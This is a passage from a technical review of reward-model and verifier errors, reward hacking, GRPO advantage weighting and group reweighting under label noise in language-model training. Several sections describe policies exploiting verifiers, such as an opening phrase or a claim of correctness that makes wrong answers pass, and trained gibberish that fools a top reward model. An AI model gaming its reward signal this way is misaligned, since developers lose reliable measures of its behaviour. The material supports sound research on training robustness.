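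These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation. Aouad and colleagues studied the same question in 2026, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. The peak true gain grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99% of the variation in the peak, compared with 57% for growth in proportion to the number of comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted that proxy's peaks almost as well.

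In this theory, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the useful KL budget from 7.1 to 13.3 and the maximum true gain by 37%. A domain with a hundredth of the labels therefore keeps much more than a hundredth of the useful KL budget. The experiments measured best-of-n sampling and reweighted samples, so they don't show whether a policy trained by reinforcement learning follows the same curve.

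Pressure can also fail when the proxy reward is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied heavy-tailed errors, where the chance of an error larger than *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. Suppose the reference policy's chance of scoring above *x* is 1/x³, so that it scores above 100,000 once in 10¹⁵ responses. A policy that does so once in 10,000 responses gains about 10 points of average proxy reward at a KL divergence of only 0.002, so a KL penalty does almost nothing to prevent it. True reward hardly changes, because the rest of the policy's responses can stay the same.

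Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper bound, weakening the penalty can raise true reward without limit. The result requires independence, as their counterexample shows. In it, errors average zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre responses have any. The highest scores then go to mediocre responses with errors that raise their scores, and true reward stops improving.

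They examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. An adversarial search for high-scoring text also found no scores extreme enough to exploit easily. They concluded that dependence between error and quality, as in the length example, probably explains the falling curves of 2022. Later results from Aouad and colleagues fit this view, since a theory that assumes normally distributed rewards matched them closely. Pass-or-fail verifiers cannot produce heavy tails, because their rewards never exceed 1.

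### When correct answers are rare

A verifier can have a high J and still reward mostly wrong responses. Suppose 2% of a policy's responses to a hard prompt are right, and the verifier passes 90% of right responses and 5% of wrong ones. J is then 0.85. Out of 1,000 responses, the verifier passes 18 right ones and 49 wrong ones, so only 27% of the rewarded responses are right.

The average update still favors right answers. Wrong responses make up 73% of rewarded responses but 98% of all responses, so a wrong response is less likely to be rewarded than a right one. In large groups, a right response has an average advantage of +3.3 and a wrong one −0.07. The few wrong responses that pass are strongly reinforced, but if the verifier passes them at random, the next update is just as likely to discourage similar responses.

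The errors don't average out if the false positives share a behavior that the policy can learn. Suppose that the same 49 wrong responses all open with a phrase that makes the verifier pass them every time, and that the verifier rejects every other wrong response. J is still 0.85 at the start. But the phrase earns a reward every time, while right answers earn one only 90% of the time, and the phrase is more than twice as common. The formula for the best policy gives these results:

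| w/β | Right answers, random false positives | Right answers, shared phrase | Responses with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| 3 | 21% | 13% | 44% |
| 6 | 77% | 18% | 79% |
| 10 | 99% | 13% | 87% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 5% | 95% |

With the shared phrase, accuracy peaks at 18% when w/β is about 5. At that point the phrase appears in 90% of wrong responses, so the verifier passes right and wrong responses equally often and J is zero. More pressure makes J negative and lowers accuracy. Values this large are not unusual. With a raw reward of 1 and DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04, w/β is 25 before any domain weight is applied.

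The outcome depends on how reliably the phrase fools the verifier. If it worked only half the time, right answers would earn more reward on average, and training would eventually favor them. An error rate from a fixed test set cannot distinguish these cases. Egashira and colleagues observed complete collapse in a controlled run that started with a very low false-positive rate.

### How GRPO treats a lone success

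Rare successes also get unusually large advantages in GRPO. If a group contains n⁺ rewarded and n⁻ unrewarded responses, each rewarded one has an advantage of √(n⁻/n⁺). *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a lone rewarded response in a group of 16 gets 3.87, while each rewarded response in an evenly split group gets 1. In the example with 2% right answers and random false positives, 38% of groups of 16 have exactly one rewarded response, and that response is wrong in 73% of those groups. In these cases, GRPO would give the wrong response nearly four times the advantage that a right one gets in an evenly split group.

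The prompt as a whole gets less weight, however. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that GRPO's update for a prompt equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by a contrast between the rewarded and unrewarded responses. The standard deviation is 0.24 when one of 16 responses is rewarded and 0.5 when half are. If the contrasts are equally large, the prompt with one rewarded response moves the policy about half as much as the evenly split prompt. Dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as Zhou and colleagues did, squares this factor and reduces the first prompt's weight to less than a quarter of the second's.

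Bay and Yearick calculate that at a 5% success rate, a group of eight responses delivers on average only 54% of the update that a very large group would, mainly because most groups contain no success. Reaching 95% takes 69 responses per prompt. In *MCPO*, Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that most prompts in their mathematics training had very low or very high success rates, where GRPO gives them little weight. Gupta and Joshi add that comparisons within a group tend to underestimate advantages on hard prompts, because a group that happens to contain a success makes the prompt look easier than it is.

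False positives partly undo this low weighting, because the weight depends on how many responses pass, whether or not they are correct. With a perfect verifier and a 2% success rate, 72% of groups of 16 would receive no reward and leave the policy unchanged. With the imperfect verifier from the example, only 33% would. The faulty verifier therefore makes the prompt's rewards less reliable and also gives the prompt more influence on training, even before the developer upweights it.

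Wang and colleagues propose an alternative called SignBalance. It gives each correct response a fixed advantage *c*, even if it is the only correct one in its group, and each wrong response −c × n⁺/n⁻, so the positive and negative advantages in a group still cancel. They are more concerned with lucky guesses than with verifier errors. On a four-choice question, guessing alone produces an average of four correct answers in a group of 16, and GRPO rewards them the same as reasoned ones.

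The experiments used about 7,500 mathematics problems for training and eight benchmarks for testing. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 36.6% for SignBalance and 34.2% for GRPO, but DAPO, a GRPO variant that discards groups with identical rewards, reached 36.3%. Compared with GRPO, SignBalance raised accuracy from 65.6% to 71.9% on SAT mathematics but lowered it from 56.6% to 53.6% on MATH-500, where most questions do not offer answer choices. All the reported SAT scores are multiples of 1/64, so the SAT gain may amount to four questions. With a 3-billion-parameter model, SignBalance's average lead over GRPO shrank to one point, and MATH-500 accuracy rose slightly.

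The 7-billion-parameter search agent averaged 37.8% on six question-answering sets, compared with 36.0% for an earlier agent, Search-R1. In the smallest model, removing the dependence on group composition added 0.9 points over GRPO, and balancing the positive and negative advantages added another 1.5. Much of the gain therefore came from this balancing rather than from shrinking the advantage of lone successes.

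The experiments used answer matching against known solutions, so they do not show whether SignBalance protects against a verifier that passes wrong answers. SignBalance also puts rare, hard domains at a disadvantage, because it makes a prompt's total weight proportional to its pass rate. A prompt with one success in 16 gets an eighth of the weight of an evenly split one, compared with about half under GRPO. A developer who wanted to favor hard prompts would need a larger domain weight to compensate, which would bring back some of the extra push on lone false positives.

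## Audits: where reward models and verifiers are least accurate

In an audit, researchers run a reward model or verifier on a fixed set of responses whose quality they already know and count its mistakes. Audits that break results down by language, subject or difficulty are the most direct test of whether errors are larger where data are sparse. Researchers have found very large errors in some of these sparse domains, but a shortage of reward labels is only one possible cause, and for verifiers it is rarely the main one.

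### Small languages

In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested two open reward models on Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, four languages of India. They machine-translated three English datasets of human preferences, reviewed the translations by hand, and tested each model on 700 pairs of responses from each dataset in each language. The table shows how often each model scored the preferred response higher, with the 8-billion-parameter model first and the 3-billion-parameter model second. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

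| Language | Safety | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Long answers to questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodo | 54.3 / 53.2 | 50.3 / 51.2 | 51.7 / 54.6 |
| Santali | 43.8 / 51.9 | 61.0 / 56.4 | 45.9 / 53.3 |
| Manipuri | 47.9 / 53.7 | 59.3 / 51.1 | 48.9 / 46.5 |
| Odia | 62.5 / 52.3 | 50.1 / 56.2 | 53.2 / 54.8 |

With 700 pairs, a model that guessed at random would usually score within about 4 points of 50%, and 14 of the 24 results fall in that range. The tables have no English column, so they don't show how much the change of language lowered accuracy. Labelers often disagree about such pairs, so accuracy in English could also be well below 100%.

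On the safety set, the larger model's scores separated safe from unsafe responses clearly in English and reasonably well in Hindi, but in Bodo the scores for the two groups overlapped heavily. For a request to explain how to hotwire a car, the model scored the unsafe Bodo answer higher (−2.45) than the safe one (−3.64).

Broader multilingual benchmarks mostly leave out low-resource languages such as Bodo. The best known, M-RewardBench, is an English test of reward models translated into more than twenty languages. *Lost in Translation* (2026) points out that none of them counts as low-resource, and adds Kazakh for its own tests. *mR3* (2025) describes existing reward models as still worse outside English. *CroCo* (2026) reports that a more recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, beat the models originally tested on M-RewardBench, but this improvement is in widely spoken languages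 and is little evidence of accuracy in Bodo.

The size of the scores can also vary with language. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) tested four multilingual reward models on the same pairs in 23 languages and reported a bias towards higher scores in lower-resource languages. GRPO removes any bonus that all responses to a prompt share, because it subtracts the group's mean. The bonus can still do harm if the policy can earn it by switching languages. It can also mislead a developer who compares raw scores across languages to decide which need extra weight.

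### Professional domains

Results for specialist subjects are less consistent. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a flawed one. Of these, 784 concern law, policy and compliance. Two New York attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers for these pairs. A language model then rewrote each good answer to introduce one flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure. Law students reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs are general-purpose and come from the hard chat section of an earlier benchmark.

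The researchers tested eight open reward models on 548 professional pairs and all the general pairs. The table pools each model's results across types of flaw, weighting each type by its number of pairs. The last column gives the type of professional flaw on which each model did worst.

| Reward model | Professional pairs right | General pairs right | Worst professional type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3, 0.6B | 71% | 63% | False authority, 34% |
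| InternLM2, 1.8B | 74% | 65% | Broken reasoning, 46% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2, 3B | 66% | 85% | Missing caveats, 21% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2, 3B | 82% | 83% | False authority, 66% |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | 81% | 58% | Missing caveats, 57% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1, 8B | 80% | 89% | False authority, 61% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3, 8B | 78% | 64% | Missing caveats, 40% |
| InternLM2, 20B | 83% | 76% | Broken reasoning, 61% |

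Five of the eight models did better on the professional pairs, the opposite of what the premise predicts. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different kinds of flaws, and the general pairs may be harder. Still, it provides no evidence that reward models are generally worse at law than at ordinary conversation. Ghosal and colleagues also tested a version of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, whose accuracy in Bodo was close to chance.

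Accuracy varied much more by type of flaw than between the two groups. Models that were right on nearly every pair of one type did worse than chance on another, and the types they got wrong differed from model to model. For one kind of false authority, accuracy ranged from 34% to 98% across models. An ensemble would need such differences between models to detect an error. A developer who knew only that a domain was professional could not have predicted where a given reward model would fail.

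### Rule checkers and the form of the answer

Accuracy differs most clearly between subjects for rule checkers, verifiers that use hand-written rules to compare a final answer with a key. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three common rule checkers on several models' answers to 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets. GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the key, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on 1,000 examples across mathematics and science.

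When the checkers graded answers from a strong reasoning model, their average recall (the share of right answers they passed) was between 0.86 and 0.93 in mathematics. It was 0.35, 0.47 and 0.58 on questions from other subjects, including physics and finance. Precision was at least 0.98 in both cases, so almost every answer they passed was right.

This gap arose even though every question had an answer key. The checkers failed because a right answer can take many forms. In one case the key gave an angle as π/4 and the model wrote 45°. In another, the key used the symbol for a number of combinations and the model wrote out the equivalent formula. Such mismatches are more common in science, where answers include units, words and approximations. A developer could therefore add thousands of science questions with answer keys without improving the rules' recall.

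Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) go further in *RLPR*, arguing that nobody can write adequate rules for free-form answers in general subjects. Gupta and Joshi cite a result from that work in which a rule checker scored 0.61 on general questions. The score is the chance of ranking a right response above a wrong one, with ties counting as half. For a pass-or-fail checker, 0.61 corresponds to a Youden's index *J* of only 0.22.

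A checker's configuration also affects its accuracy. In another audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four setups of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, which were all mathematically identical to the key. Two setups of a single software library gave different results on half of the cases. Two training runs with the same data can therefore have very different checker error rates.

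### Hard problems

Problem difficulty has a separate effect when a verifier has no answer key. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's solutions to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge, and logic and reading. They measured each problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it in 64 attempts each, then divided the problems into four equal groups by difficulty.

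Verifiers rejected correct answers much more often on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi report a false-negative rate of 49.0% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter. The verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they rejected correct answers when their own were wrong. In a large sample of GPT-4o's judgments, 39.1% of the false negatives on hard problems contained an error in the model's own solution.

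False positives showed no clear trend with problem difficulty for most verifiers. But two models that reasoned at length before judging also became worse at catching wrong answers as problems got harder.

On hard logic and reading problems, some verifiers did worse than chance, which means that J was below zero. To see how, suppose a question has *k* options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every right response. If wrong responses are spread evenly over the wrong options, it passes one in *k* − 1 of them:

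$$J = 0 - \frac{1}{k-1}$$

This is −0.5 with three options and −0.11 with ten. With open-ended answers, two wrong solutions rarely match, so J stays near zero. Zhou, Xu and colleagues saw the problem only in the set with three- and four-option questions. Giving such questions extra training weight would make the policy less accurate. An answer key would remove this particular failure.

### How much of this is scarcity?

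A reward model may be unreliable in a small language because it has too few preference labels or because its pretraining included too little text in that language. The Hindi result points to the second explanation. Most open reward models are trained on preferences in English and a few other large languages, so the Skywork model was probably trained on few Hindi comparisons, yet it could distinguish safe Hindi answers from unsafe ones. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to the amount of Hindi text in its pretraining. If they are right, rewards in a small language can be unreliable even when a run collects as many labels for it as for Hindi.

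Translation is another possible cause. Machine translation is usually worst in the smallest languages, and a poor translation can blur the difference that made one answer better. Manual review reduces this problem but may not remove it. Running the same test on preferences written in Bodo by native speakers would give a cleaner result.

In subjective domains, some apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 18 language model judges on disputed grading criteria. On the harder half, the judges' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on right and wrong cases) ranged from 56% to 85%. More labels from the same pool of people would not settle a criterion those people disagree on.

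Separating these causes requires an experiment that changes only the number of labels. The overoptimization studies by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues come close, and both found that training reward models on more comparisons helped. But they varied the size of the whole data set rather than the share of one domain within it, so it remains unclear how far labels from other domains make up for missing labels in that domain.

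Liu, Bo and colleagues added labels from one domain by fine-tuning each reward model on the same set of about 157 professional pairs, mixed with general preferences. They then tested each model on new pairs. On the types of flaw that each model handled worst, accuracy rose from 68% to 84% for RM-Mistral but only from 75% to 77% for one of the Skywork models.

HARVE improved those weak spots more than fine-tuning did, reaching 90% and 92% for the same two models. It uses the training pairs that the model misranked to find internal features associated with each flaw, then makes the final scoring layer less sensitive to those features, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The models must therefore already have represented much of the difference between good and flawed answers, but their scoring layers used it badly. This problem differs from a lack of subject knowledge, although finding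 and correcting it still required labeled pairs from the domain.

Ghosal and colleagues found that accuracy in the four languages rose steadily as they increased the number of labeled examples in the reward model's prompt from one to eight. The choice of examples evidently mattered at least as much as their number. A retrieval model trained on 1,000 labeled responses in the target language chose the examples from related larger languages. These examples raised the larger model's accuracy on Santali safety pairs from 43.8% to 67.9%. Examples chosen at random often did not help, and on the helpfulness set they lowered the same model's Santali accuracy from 61.0% to 58.3%.

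A cleaner test would be to delete all but 1% of the comparisons in a well-covered language such as Spanish, retrain the reward model, and measure its accuracy on the same Spanish pairs as before. Repeating this with Bodo would show whether comparisons matter more when the model is weak in the language.

### Which way the errors go

Two domains with the same error rate can pose very different risks, because a verifier that rejects correct responses loses some of the training signal, while one that accepts bad responses may teach the policy to produce them. The table compares the audits, and its last four rows come from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

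| Verifier and task | Right responses rejected | Wrong responses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule checkers, mathematics | 7–14% | Very few |
| Rule checkers, general science | 42–65% | Very few |
| Rule checker, MATH-500 problems | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model judge, MATH-500 problems | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| Weak judge, medical grading criteria | 6.8% | 10.3% |
| Weak judge, science grading criteria | 4.4% | 19.8% |

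The rule checker with a recall of 0.47 on science and the language model judge on MATH-500 both have a J of about 0.5. The science checker gives a policy almost nothing to exploit, even though science looks like the sparse, unreliable domain here. If a policy answers 20% of questions correctly, nearly every response that the science checker rewards is right, while 62% of the responses that the mathematics judge rewards are wrong. Training could reinforce any habit that those wrong responses share.

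Rejecting correct responses also leaves more groups without any reward. If the same policy gives eight responses to each question, a perfect verifier would find no correct response in 17% of groups. A checker with a recall of 0.93 would reward none in 19% of groups, and one with a recall of 0.47 would reward none in 45%. The true figure is probably higher, because the calculation assumes independent mistakes, whereas Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that a rule checker's failures cluster within a group. Upweighting the domain would speed up learning from groups that receive some reward but would not help with the rest.

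Replacing rule-based verifiers with model judges often reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Gupta and Joshi mention one exception, a mathematics reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Unlike answer matching, which tends to reject correct answers, tests for computer programs tend to accept incorrect programs when no test triggers their bugs.

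For reward models, the dangerous results are accuracies below 50%. The 43.8% on Santali safety pairs is too far below 50% to be explained by chance. It is close to the 43% in the previous section's Gaussian example, in the one case where more pressure lowered true reward. The match is only suggestive, because real preference pairs are not random draws from a policy. But the result shows that in a sparse domain, a reward model can be noisy and also prefer the worse response more often than the better one. The same model scored 61.0% on Santali helpfulness pairs, so giving Santali more weight might improve helpfulness and damage safety.

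### What a fixed test set misses

An audit measures errors on responses collected beforehand, but training changes the responses, which can greatly change the error rates. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that a 72-billion-parameter verifier caught 68% of the wrong math solutions from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. Stronger models make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, which is harder to spot than the contradictions and simple arithmetic errors of weak models. If the verifier passed 95% of right solutions in both cases, J would fall from 0.63 to 0.12.

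The comparison was between different models, and the verifier had no answer key. A single policy may not show the same pattern as it improves, especially when the verifier has a key. Huang and colleagues found that a rule-based checker with a key did have lower recall on answers from stronger reasoning models, but the drop was much smaller. Gupta and Joshi also cite a direct measurement from training against a weak judge of medical answers. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%.

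Fixed tests can also omit the responses that fool a verifier. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small verifier to judge answers better. On answers that a rule checker had failed to confirm, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62, but a policy trained against it still learned to exploit it. They then tested a range of verifiers on wrong answers designed to fool them. When a wrong answer began by claiming to be correct, the fine-tuned verifier accepted it 35% of the time, up from 22% before fine-tuning. Another verifier, which gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, accepted almost none of these answers.

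A high score on a standard benchmark does not guarantee that a reward model is reliable either. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to attack the reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a widely used test. Its gibberish scored an average of 43.8, compared with 17.5 for answers from GPT-5. Random strings of tokens scored below zero, so unfamiliar text alone did not produce high scores. The attack scrambled the model's output before scoring it and used no KL penalty, so an ordinary policy would be much less likely to find such text.

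A high error rate in an audit can also overstate the danger. The leaky test suites in the previous section passed many wrong programs, but their false positives did not increase during training. To find out which errors matter, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false positives and false negatives separately on the policy's own responses, at the start and end of training. They also recommend testing model-based verifiers with responses designed to fool them.

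## Experiments that give scarce data more weight

Researchers can find errors through audits, but they have to train a model to see how extra weight changes the effect of those errors. This is easiest to see in supervised learning, where a model learns from a fixed set of labeled examples. Because the labels stay the same as the model changes, researchers can corrupt a known share of them, vary how much weight the examples get, and measure accuracy on clean data.

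### Weights that follow the loss

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, chooses group weights automatically. It trains a model to do as well as possible on its worst group:

$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

Here L_g is the average loss of group *g* for a model with parameters θ, and the weights q_g are never negative and add up to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. In practice, the weights usually move there gradually. After each step, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by exp(ηL_g), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1 again. If one group's loss stays 0.2 above another's and η is 0.1, the ratio of their weights grows by 2% per step, reaching 7 after 100 steps and about 400 after 300.

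This works well when a high loss means the model has neglected a group. A common test is Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary training classifies only 62.6% of its worst group correctly, while group DRO classifies 90.6% correctly.

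A high loss can also come from wrong labels. If a random fifth of a group's labels are wrong, a model does best by giving the true class a probability of 0.8, which still leaves an average loss of 0.50. The loss on a clean group can fall close to zero, so the weight moves to the noisy group and stays there.

Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, showed this with 1,000 artificial examples in three groups of 450, 450 and 100. All three groups followed the same labeling rule, but the researchers flipped 20% of the training labels in one of the large groups. Their linear classifier was too simple to memorize the flipped labels, so that group's loss stayed highest, and group DRO trained only on that group and left out the small, clean one. Group DRO's worst-group test loss was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for the researchers' own method, which favors the group whose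 gradient most reduces the average loss across all groups.

The noisy group in this test was large, so the result does not show that small groups get bad weights. Another test comes closer to showing this. Its groups had 499, 499 and 2 examples, and the correct decision boundary rotated by 30 degrees from each group to the next. Group DRO split its weight equally between the first and last groups, so two examples received half of the total weight, 250 times their share of the data. The worst group's loss was 0.77, compared with 0.59 for the alternative method. All the labels were correct, but two examples are too few to locate a boundary.

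### Wrong labels in larger models

Larger networks can memorize wrong labels, and group DRO then does much worse. Jo and colleagues flipped a random share of the training labels in Waterbirds and CelebA. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and blond men are the rare group. The table gives worst-group accuracy for group DRO and for POTER, a method they propose.

| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
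|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| Waterbirds, POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 89.3% | 66.9% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| CelebA, POTER | 90.4% | 87.6% | 82.8% | 78.2% |

Both tasks have two classes, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. With 30% of labels flipped, group DRO is barely better than guessing on its worst group, although Youden's index *J* for the labels is still 0.4. In the theory of noisy verifiers, a positive *J* always leads to improvement, but that theory assumes new responses with new errors. Here the network trains on the same wrong labels repeatedly. Reinforcement learning falls between the two cases, because the policy writes new responses while a verifier with a systematic fault repeats the same mistake.

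This comparison leaves out ordinary training on the same noisy labels, so it cannot show how much of the drop is due to the weights. The weights can still help when labels are noisy. On a set of colored digits built with 25% label noise, Jo and colleagues report worst-group accuracy of 73.1% for group DRO and 3.4% for ordinary training.

They also confined the flipped labels to the minority groups, which is the closest supervised match to a rare domain with a poor scorer. One method they tested, KNN-RAD, corrects each label using similar examples, then retrains the model's last layer. As the share of flipped labels in the minority groups rose from 10% to 60%, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.1% to 7.5%. At 60%, these labels are wrong more often than right and J is −0.2, so the sign condition predicts accuracy far below chance. On CelebA, however, accuracy fell only from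 79.4% to 63.7%, possibly because clean examples from other groups still taught the model the right rule.

### Remedies that do not trust the loss

POTER weights each training example by how closely it resembles clean examples of the minority groups with the same label. It needs a small validation set with correct labels and group names. With 60% of the minority labels flipped, it reached 78.3% accuracy on the Waterbirds group where it did worst.

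Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, also rely on a small clean set. They first train a network without weights on about 90% of the data. Then they freeze everything except the last layer and retrain that layer on the remaining 10%, adjusting the weight of each example according to its influence:

$$\text{influence of example } i = -\nabla L_{\text{target}}^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i$$

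The first gradient is of the loss on the clean target set, the last is of the loss on example *i*, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. The result estimates how much the target loss would change if example *i* got slightly more weight. A negative value means the extra weight would lower that loss. Training on a mislabeled example usually raises the target loss, so the method reduces the example's weight however high its own loss is.

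When the researchers flipped up to 40% of the labels in the reweighted data, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, and nearly all mislabeled minority examples ended up with weights close to zero. The target set kept its correct labels. For a rare domain, the method therefore requires a few very reliable labels instead of many reliable ones.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) requires no group labels on the training data. Methods of this type let an adversary weight individual examples to maximize the model's loss, and an unrestricted adversary picks out mislabeled examples. The paper restricts the adversary to weights that a very simple model could compute from an example's features and label. Such a model can identify a group like "waterbird on land" but not randomly scattered errors. On clean Waterbirds data, the restriction raised worst-group accuracy from 75.5% to about 86%, and the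 method was also more robust to added random label noise than the unrestricted methods.

This protection depends on the errors having no simple pattern. A language is a simple feature, so if a reward model is unreliable throughout one language, the restricted adversary could still put heavy weight on that language. The restriction helps much more with errors from careless labelers scattered across a data set than with a badly covered domain.

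### Repeating examples or multiplying their loss

How a developer applies a chosen weight also matters. Li and colleagues trained translation models on 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian pairs. They set each language's share of the training examples proportional to its number of pairs raised to the power 1/τ, where τ is a temperature. Romanian makes up 1.1% of the examples at τ = 1 and 29% at τ = 5. To get the same average gradient as at τ = 5 while sampling at τ = 1, a developer would have to multiply the Romanian loss by about 27 and the Czech loss by 0.7.

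Li and colleagues measured the extra noise that loss weighting adds in small batches. The size of the gradient varied between batches with a variance of 0.62 under upsampling and 2.25 under loss weighting. Their theory explains the gap. If all examples have gradients of similar size, the average squared gradient under loss weighting is larger by a factor of

$$\sum_i \frac{p_i(\tau)^2}{p_i(1)}$$

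where p_i(τ) is the share of language *i* at temperature τ. For this pair of languages at τ = 5, the factor is about 8, because a Romanian example turns up rarely and then counts 27 times.

The model learned faster with upsampling at every temperature tested, but when French, with 40 million pairs, replaced Czech, the model overfitted Romanian at temperatures of 3 and 5 before it had finished learning French. At τ = 5, the model trains on each Romanian pair about 29 times for every pass through the French data. A reward model fitted to a few hundred heavily repeated comparisons also risks overfitting them.

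Li and colleagues reduced the problem by starting at τ = 5 and dropping to τ = 1 halfway through training. In a test with eight target languages, this matched constant upsampling on the smaller languages and scored 1.5 BLEU points higher on the large ones. BLEU measures overlap with reference translations. A similar schedule might limit how long a policy trains hard against a weak reward model. The translation experiments cannot test this because their models train on fixed human sentences, which they can overfit, and have no reward model to exploit.

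### Preferences from different groups

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied group DRO to human preferences. They built on Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The formula for the best policy lets β ln(π/π_ref) stand in for the reward when comparing responses to one prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry loss and taking the worst group gives

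$$\min_\pi \max_\alpha \sum_g \alpha_g\, \mathbb{E}_g\big[-\ln \sigma(\beta h)\big], \qquad h = \ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

where y_w is the preferred response, y_l the rejected one, σ the logistic function and α_g the weight of group *g*. The algorithm raises a group's weight as its losses accumulate, then scales the policy's update by that weight. It also divides by the group's share of the data, so that a comparison from a group with a 1% share counts 100 times before the adaptive weight applies.

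In simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons, the reward functions were known, so the policy's choices could be checked against true reward. The robust method had a smaller worst-group error than ordinary training, whether the groups differed in size, in the kinds of responses compared, or in both. Weighting each group by the inverse of its size helped when the sizes differed, but had no effect when they were equal because both groups then got the same weight. These simulations are evidence that extra weight can improve true reward for a small group when its comparisons reflect what the group wants.

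The researchers also trained a 2-billion-parameter model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. For each question, the most popular answer in a country was the preferred response and a random other answer was the rejected one. Robust training improved the loss and accuracy of the worst group and narrowed the gap between countries. It gave the most weight to the second and fifth groups. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, which would show that weighting groups by their loss does not necessarily favor those with little data.

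Group robust training may instead favor groups whose members disagree. The lowest possible average loss is 0.33 for a group in which 90% prefer the same answer, and 0.67 for one in which only 60% do. Training would keep moving weight to the second group even after the policy had learned that group's preferences perfectly. A rare domain with confused or careless labelers would gain weight for the same reason.

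Ramesh, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that concentrating on the worst group can lower average performance, and offer an adjustable compromise between worst-group and average performance. The survey experiment cannot show reward hacking, because it tests the model on preferences from the same survey and the policy never writes answers for a scorer to grade.

### Reinforcement learning with exact rewards

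In reinforcement learning, the policy produces its own training data, so giving some data extra weight could in principle lead the policy to new errors in the scorer. Zhou and colleagues tested their three domain weights, each combined with their difficulty weight, on training sets in which one domain supplied 75% of the 4,000 prompts. The table gives accuracy averaged over five tests and four such training sets.

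| Training method | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 46.2% | 65.0% | 26.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 47.1% | 64.9% | 26.0% |
| Log domain weight only | 45.9% | 65.0% | 27.0% |
| Log domain weight and difficulty weight | 47.8% | 64.9% | 27.9% |
| Squared-log domain weight and difficulty weight | 47.1% | 64.8% | 24.9% |
| Inverse-frequency domain weight and difficulty weight | 47.3% | 64.8% | 25.6% |

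Of the three domain weights, the mild logarithmic one worked best for every model. The two stronger ones left Llama less accurate than standard GRPO did. Exploited false positives are an unlikely cause of this drop, because exact matching against an answer key rarely rewards a wrong answer. Larger and noisier updates are a more plausible cause. A drop in accuracy after heavy upweighting is therefore not enough to show reward hacking.

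Comparing the second and third rows is the fairest test of the domain weight, since neither method divides by the standard deviation. Adding the weight changed accuracy by −1.2, +0.1 and +1.0 points. Differences this small may be chance, since Llama's scores under standard GRPO varied by eight points depending on which domain dominated the training data.

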